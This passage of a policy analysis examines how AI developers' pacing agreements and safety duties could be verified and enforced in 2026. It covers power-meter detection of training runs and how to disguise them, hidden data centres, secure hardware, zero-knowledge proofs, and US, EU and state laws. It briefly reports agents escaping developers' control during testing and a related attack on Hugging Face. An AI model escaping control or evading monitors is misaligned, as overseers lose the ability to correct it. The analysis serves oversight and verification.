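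The re-checks from Gujarat would be the most useful addition to current practice and do not require a large pool of evaluators. A second team with different funders could re-examine the records behind a random fifth of an evaluator's main findings. If one finding in each report were too lenient, and the second team always recognised it when it was in the sample, the team would have about a 67% chance of catching at least one over five reports (1 − 0.8⁵). It would miss more in practice, because experts can honestly disagree about ambiguous evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to show their secrets to a few more people, but not publish them.

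## How could rivals verify that each is holding back?

Anthropic plans to delay training its next model by at least six weeks and to try waiting 14 days between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI cannot check either promise. If OpenAI slowed down in response while Anthropic secretly carried on, OpenAI would fall behind for nothing. A wary rival would also notice Anthropic's statement in its share-sale filing, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

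### When does cheating pay?

Suppose two companies agree to slow down. Let G be what one of them would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, c the chance that someone catches it, and L what it would then lose. Cheating does not pay when:

c × L > G

If a secret speed-up is worth $2 billion and the chance of detection is 40%, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion to deter it. A large fine or the loss of major customers might be enough.

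If the gain is instead a decisive lead worth $500 billion, the penalty at the same chance of detection has to exceed $1.25 trillion, which is close to Anthropic's market value at the end of November. A court cannot take more from a company than it has. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would have to exceed $500 billion to deter the company, and a company with a decisive lead might be too powerful for anyone to punish.

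Early detection can stop a cheater from getting the lead at all. The cheater then keeps G only if it isn't caught, so the condition becomes c × L > (1 − c) × G. With a 90% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter cheating for a $500 billion gain falls from about $556 billion to about $56 billion. Rivals therefore need checks that work within days or weeks, before a secret lead becomes decisive.

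### What would someone have to observe?

An agreement could limit several things, and some are much easier to observe than others:

| What the agreement limits | Who could see it | How a company could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Chip makers, cloud companies, electricity suppliers | Renting through intermediaries, or using small or disguised sites |
| Large training runs | Anyone with a power meter at the site, or an inspector with its logs | Disguising the run as ordinary service to customers |
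| Capability of unreleased models | Staff and embedded evaluators | Leaving the best model off the list, or making it underperform |
| Use of AI in research | Staff and evaluators who can see internal records | Labelling research as routine engineering |

Ownership records already show who owns most of the world's frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. These records show how much a company could train, but not what it is doing with its chips.

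Power meters can help rivals detect each other's large training runs. During such a run, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and a lighter phase in which they exchange results, so the site's electricity use pulses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this pulse as it drifts. In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate.

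Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one defeated the detector: varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result. A meter could thus raise c and also lower G, because a cheater would need more computing power.

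The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If an inspector repeated it every day for a year, an honest site would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. An alarm should therefore lead to an inspection rather than directly to a penalty. The detector also responds to any regular pulse, so other equipment could set it off. Nobody has yet shown that it works at a real data centre.

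AI use in research is the hardest to limit. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up its own development. Until one exists, a duty to monitor recursive self-improvement cannot bind anyone. Anthropic's 14-day wait is easier to check because an evaluator could search the logs for research tasks that used the new model. But the company and the evaluator would still have to agree on when training had finished.

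### Checking without exposing secrets

Companies don't want to prove that they are going slowly by showing rivals their training methods. One solution is for them to agree on a limit and choose an inspector they all trust to check it. The inspector studies each company's records, interviews its staff, and tells its rivals only whether the company kept to the limit. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable.

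METR has demonstrated part of this verification by measuring Anthropic's pace of progress from internal data. But that study took 11 weeks, almost twice as long as the six-week delay a rival might want to verify, and METR was not checking compliance with a limit. Zvi reports that Transluce hopes to use an eight-week follow-up at OpenAI early in 2027 to learn how test results inform release decisions. An inspector costs little compared with a training run, but the inspector learns secrets that could leak, and the rival has to accept the inspector's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

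Secure hardware would reduce the need to trust a person. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip takes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key. An outsider can then compare that fingerprint with the approved program's, without seeing the model or its data. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use such areas to protect biometric logins.

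*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant chip for this purpose because its protected area is on the AI processor itself, but concludes that regulators could not rely on it without more research. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Nvidia has documented the feature for two generations of chips, but none of the four vendors the paper examined offers it through its programming interface. Secure hardware slows the work only slightly. Its main weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip's maker and design.

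A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it or requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how this works for AI. The developer commits to the model's weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them. It then writes the computation as a huge set of equations and has to convince a verifier that they all hold. The verifier sends random challenges, and a developer that has cheated is overwhelmingly likely to give an answer that fails the verifier's check. One common method can check a sum of 2³⁰ terms, about a billion, in 30 rounds of challenges.

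Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow. Xia and colleagues report that it takes close to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) processed one text correctly. Proving a single step of fine-tuning (light further training) takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a three-month training run on the same chips would take about 250 years.

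*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this cost by proving something about the finished model instead of the whole training run:

1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text.
2. The developer commits to one version of the model.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts, when it is too late for the developer to tune the model to them.
4. The developer proves the model's score without revealing its weights.

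For a model with 13 billion parameters, generating the proof took 131 seconds for the operations the method covers, and checking it took less than half a second. But this method guards against a developer that exaggerates how good its model is. A developer that had agreed to hold back would instead want its model to look worse, and could commit to an old model while training a better one elsewhere.

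Secure hardware has a similar gap, because it gives no information about chips that the developer has not declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore propose checking that a site's declared work accounts for all of its computing. An inspector would rerun parts of the declared work on separate, secure chips and use sensors such as power meters to estimate the site's total computing. If the estimate is 100 units and the declared work accounts for 92, the other 8 might be an error in the estimate or a hidden training run, and the inspector would have to find out which.

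### A published score

Companies can also publish data that lets rivals follow their progress. In November 2026 OpenAI released a measure called log-perplexity for its models since GPT-3.5. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th token that actually appeared in a test text of N tokens, then:

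log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower score means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to a rise in the typical probability given to the correct token, from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

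Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at perplexity scores of around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring and understanding their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not suggest a first limit or a date.

A company could respect such a limit and still make its models much more capable. Log-perplexity measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses most of what later training adds. As Zvi points out, the score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved greatly. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness.

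Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft made such a comparison by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies happened to use the same tokens, which most rivals do not.

Publishing put OpenAI at a disadvantage by showing competitors how far it had got, so it is some evidence of good faith. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and a rival cannot tell whether it left out a better model. Revealing exact scores could also make a close race more dangerous, so an inspector might report only whether a company had crossed the limit.

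Zvi and several others have called on Anthropic to publish its scores too. Zvi accepts that securities law may make this difficult before 14 December, when the quiet period after the company's share sale ends.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or merely limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output. If the court found that the agreement had no other purpose, it would be unlikely to accept safety as a justification. An agreement to fund safety research together, while each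 company set its own timetable, would be much easier to defend.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Public support for a rival's essay seems weak evidence of a binding agreement. A common limit with shared data and penalties would be stronger evidence, so the features that would help rivals trust a slowdown could also increase the legal risk.

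Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start giving the public more confidence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They may have had different activities in mind, since a company can let evaluators in on its own but needs its rivals' agreement to set a joint limit.

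PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical details of cyber threats. That statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

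Most of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision in doubting that the law lets agencies weigh safety against lost competition. If that is right, guidance could protect shared testing standards but probably not a joint limit on progress. A limit imposed by law would avoid much of the problem because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

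### Between the United States and China

Antitrust law would not stop two governments from agreeing to slow down, but checking on each other would be harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. No court could reliably fine either country, so the main penalty would be sanctions or a return to racing, which might not deter a state that expected to be far ahead by then.

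Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). But the layers can fail together, as in a data centre that nobody knows about, which would have no inspector, meter or interception device.

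Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point in verification. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. If a state actively hid its sites, outsiders could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 chips under the sea, but maintaining them there would be very difficult, and using an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier.

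New chips are easier to track than existing ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the memory they need. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million existing chips to their owners. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

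Secure hardware is also harder to use between the United States and China. China would have little reason to trust a protected area that an American company designed, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring devices that both sides have inspected, but many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Foreign inspectors might steal a model's weights. Whistleblowers in an authoritarian state could face punishment much worse than losing a job.

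American policy could make verification easier or harder. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and end its remote access to data centres, InfoCom reports. These restrictions could slow Chinese developers, but could also push them towards domestic chips and sites that are harder for outsiders to monitor. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some export bans.

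China also has reasons to doubt American intentions. The state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese officials would have little reason to admit inspectors under rules they did not help write.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could start soonest, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The devices will take longer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that countries that distrust each other have the option of an agreement.

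## What does the law require developers to show?

Rivals cannot force one another to open their records, but governments can, and a law can bind every developer in its territory at once. So far most of the rules on frontier AI require a developer to publish its own conclusions about safety, and few require it to convince anyone else. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Regime and status | What the developer must show | To whom, and when | Standard | Who checks | If the evidence falls short |
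|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | That it has assessed and reduced the largest risks | The EU's AI Office, normally by release | Under the Code, acceptable by criteria the developer sets and justifies | The developer, outside evaluators (with exceptions) and the AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction or recall |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | That it has a safety framework and follows it | The public, by release; the state, for incidents and internal use | The developer's own framework | The Attorney General, by suing | Up to $1 million per violation |
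| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | The public and a new state office | The developer's own framework | The state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal executive order of June 2026 (voluntary) | How good a model is at cyberattacks | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Classified | The National Security Agency and others | No penalty |
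| White House accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | That its internal controls work | An outside auditor and a board committee, at no fixed time | None set | An auditor the company chooses | The board should see that staff fix the problem |
| Negligence claim (existing law) | Nothing, until the victim makes a case | A court, after harm | More likely than not | The court | The developer pays damages |
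| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | For the largest developers, that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed verifier, continuously | Benefits greater than risk | The verifier | Fines; a halt only if catastrophe is imminent |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the power to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it carries the burden of persuasion. It has to substantiate the argument, and the Commission can reject it.

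Developers in the group must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do so. Each signatory decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and releases a model only if it judges the risk to be within that limit. It then justifies that judgement in a report, close to a safety case, which it sends to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

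Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or an early search found nobody suitable. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer, so companies may often be able to say they found nobody.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. But the Commission does not approve models before release, so it may find a weak report only after the model is on sale. The developer also chooses the limit it has to meet, as Anthropic did when it changed its threshold for novel weapons.

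### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack, it covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to hire any. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature, describes such duties as largely public reporting.

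The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its framework, which rewards vague promises. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the dispute was about what OpenAI's own wording meant. Zvi also points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore keep its ambitious promises out of the document the law enforces. A $1 million fine is also unlikely to change a release date, since by the earlier estimate, leaving $20 billion of chips idle for six weeks would cost about $460 million.

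SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). But a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it unless it met another part of the definition, such as the one on models that deceive their developers.

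New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a law in Illinois similarly require developers to publish a framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had kept all its own promises. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to SB 53, without the ban.

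### Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets rules for their independence, such as a ban on assigning anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months. SB 813 lets the state give some auditors the higher status of independent verification organisation. Developers do not have to undergo an audit under SB 813, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Verifiers can take money from the companies they assess if the payment does not depend on the result, so they still have an incentive to please companies that might hire them again, as Gujarat's factory auditors did.

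California has not yet set up either system. Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and start registering auditors by 1 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have changed the burden of proof in court. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Victims already have to prove carelessness, but under this rule a certificate could have defeated a claim from a victim without access to the developer's records. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one.

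California's SB 1119 requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent audits for child safety, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. On 18 November, state officials recommended that the state set baseline standards for frontier models, require independent checks throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California. They also proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement. The legislature has not enacted these recommendations.

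### Federal policy: voluntary on paper

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence. It sets no comparable test for biological weapons or loss of control.

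Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

Under an ordinary licensing law, a developer would know what it had to prove and could appeal if the regulator refused. Export controls give companies much less protection, because Congress exempted most decisions under them from the usual procedures for public comment and judicial review. This lets the government act quickly, but outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on good evidence. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the review framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public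 Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it. They agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

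### Who has to prove what after harm?

Liability law applies when someone has already suffered harm. In a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it was careless, and that the carelessness caused the damage. An American judge gave a well-known test for carelessness in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the amount by which it would have reduced the chance of harm, and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is careless when:

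B < P × L

Suppose a $10 million filter would have cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It would have prevented $25 million in expected losses, so a careful developer would have installed it. But the victim has to establish these figures, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Causation is also hard to prove. If a criminal used a model, two textbooks and a search engine, the victim has to show that the attack would probably have failed without the model.

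In a strict liability claim over a defective product, the victim must prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless, and the maker's care is no defence. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a person shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker may have to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. An AI developer would bear that burden of persuasion if the court treated its model as a product.

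The EU has also made such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when the victim has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury or lost data, but not businesses' financial losses.

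Amodei wants liability to stay based on fault. In a passage Zvi quotes, he writes that companies should pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them. Strict liability would be more expensive for developers, including Anthropic, but victims would not have to reconstruct a safety decision from outside the company. Neither rule works well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

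### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

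The suit makes two claims, neither of them for negligence or product liability. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show a fraudulent practice, the state must prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive them. The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the rights of the community. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the social value of the testing. The state carries the burden of proof on both claims.

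The complaint also says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

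Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a $2,500 penalty for each violation. The total per defendant would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $25 billion if it counted each of 10 million misled customers. The order to change OpenAI's practices may therefore matter more than the penalties, unless the court counts violations by customer.

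The case could require companies to defend their voluntary safety claims. A developer that promises careful testing in a blog post breaks no AI statute if it tests carelessly, but a state can argue that the promise deceived the public. The Attorney General can also demand internal records, and his office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. But if much of the state's evidence comes from what OpenAI disclosed, other companies may decide to investigate less or publish less. Firm duties to report incidents would reduce that temptation, because failing to report would also be an offence.

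### Protection for employees who speak up

SB 53 shifts the burden of proof most clearly in whistleblower cases. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove that it would have taken the same action without the report, by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the ordinary civil one.

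The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not mention outside evaluators. An employee who tells METR about a hidden incident may therefore be less protected than one who tells the state, even if METR could investigate sooner. Adding evaluators to the list would help embedded assessment without letting employees reveal secrets to anyone they like.

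Federal protection against retaliation remains a proposal. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, included a section on it. The draft was later split into 11 bills, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk, lists no such section.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. In September it was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a combined package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

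The bill would require more of larger developers. Any company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to publish a report on it. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

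The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires safeguards good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This resembles the rule for releasing a model when p × H is less than (1 − p) × D, and it doesn't require developers to add every safeguard that is worth its cost. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the developer had refused to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would halve the risk, although that refusal would be careless under the barge test. Regulators could set stricter minimum requirements.

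The developer would have to satisfy its verifier, but the government would carry the burden of proof if it wanted to stop a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the Commerce Secretary could suspend development, internal use or release only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary decisions. Federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds only through this process, so it might prevent a repeat of the June export controls.

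If a model fell short of the benchmark but was not an imminent danger, the government could fine a developer that violated its duties up to $1 million per violation per day. Over six weeks, the maximum fine for one violation would be $42 million, far less than the cost of the idle chips in the earlier example. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that championed licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

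### Amodei's five principles

Amodei supported transparency laws in 2025 because he thought detailed rules might miss the real dangers. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough to justify more than transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory third-party tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

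Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation that would cover more than the release of models. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Speed limits would stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and the law would also control the pace of progress across the frontier. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A speed limit doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular model is dangerous, which is useful when tests are unreliable, but it would also delay safe models.

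Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, but the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, this clause targets laws such as SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. It would probably also block California's recommendation for mandatory verification. General laws would remain in force, apparently including the kind Bonta is using against OpenAI.

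Zvi agrees with the call for audited risk reports but doubts that the law can specify them well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. Without a standard for what counts as failing, a developer could comply by filing a long, unhelpful report.

### Capture, cost and immature tests

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The danger is real, since SB 813 directs officials to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and large developers can afford audits that a newcomer would struggle to pay for. But companies also influence rules by weakening them. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed amendments to SB 813 that removed a state safety commission, dropped provisions for minimum standards and made clear that audits were optional. Leaving companies to write their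 own frameworks gives them more control than any of these proposals would. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to demonstrate independence from the industry and have Congress's auditors report on it every year, although developers would still choose their own verifiers.

The bill's sponsors respond to concerns about cost by saying that it targets a handful of companies. A co-sponsor quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says that tying the rules to large research budgets lets smaller innovators keep working. Most startups never train a model with 10²⁶ operations. But high thresholds could miss a small company with a dangerous model, and the bill would let regulators raise the thresholds but not lower them. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future (AGORA, *California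 SB 53*, 2025). A better threshold would also depend on what a model can do.

The objection that tests are immature is harder to answer. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that BSA opposed both Californian bills partly because national and international standards for AI audits were still developing. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the FRONTIER Act deals with this by licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, so that methods can improve as models do. Fathom adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice.

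Revocation works best when failures are frequent and visible. A verifier that wrongly passes models with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Regulators would need to check its methods long before then, for instance by having a second verifier repeat part of the work. Immature tests are a good reason not to fix one benchmark in law, but a weaker reason to exempt developers from outside checks, since developers rely on the same tests when they declare their own models safe.

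### Demonstration or disclosure?

Among the AI rules now in force, only the EU's come close to requiring a developer to show a regulator that its model is safe. Signatories of the Code must justify their conclusion that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge that conclusion. But the developer chooses the criteria and can release the model before the regulator has agreed.

California requires developers to disclose their own assessments and keep their own promises, and New York will do the same from January. A company could candidly report that its model was dangerous, release it, and still comply, provided its framework allowed the release. The federal order and the White House accord do not legally require even disclosure. Liability can make a developer defend its decisions, but usually only after a victim or a state has produced enough evidence to cast doubt on them.
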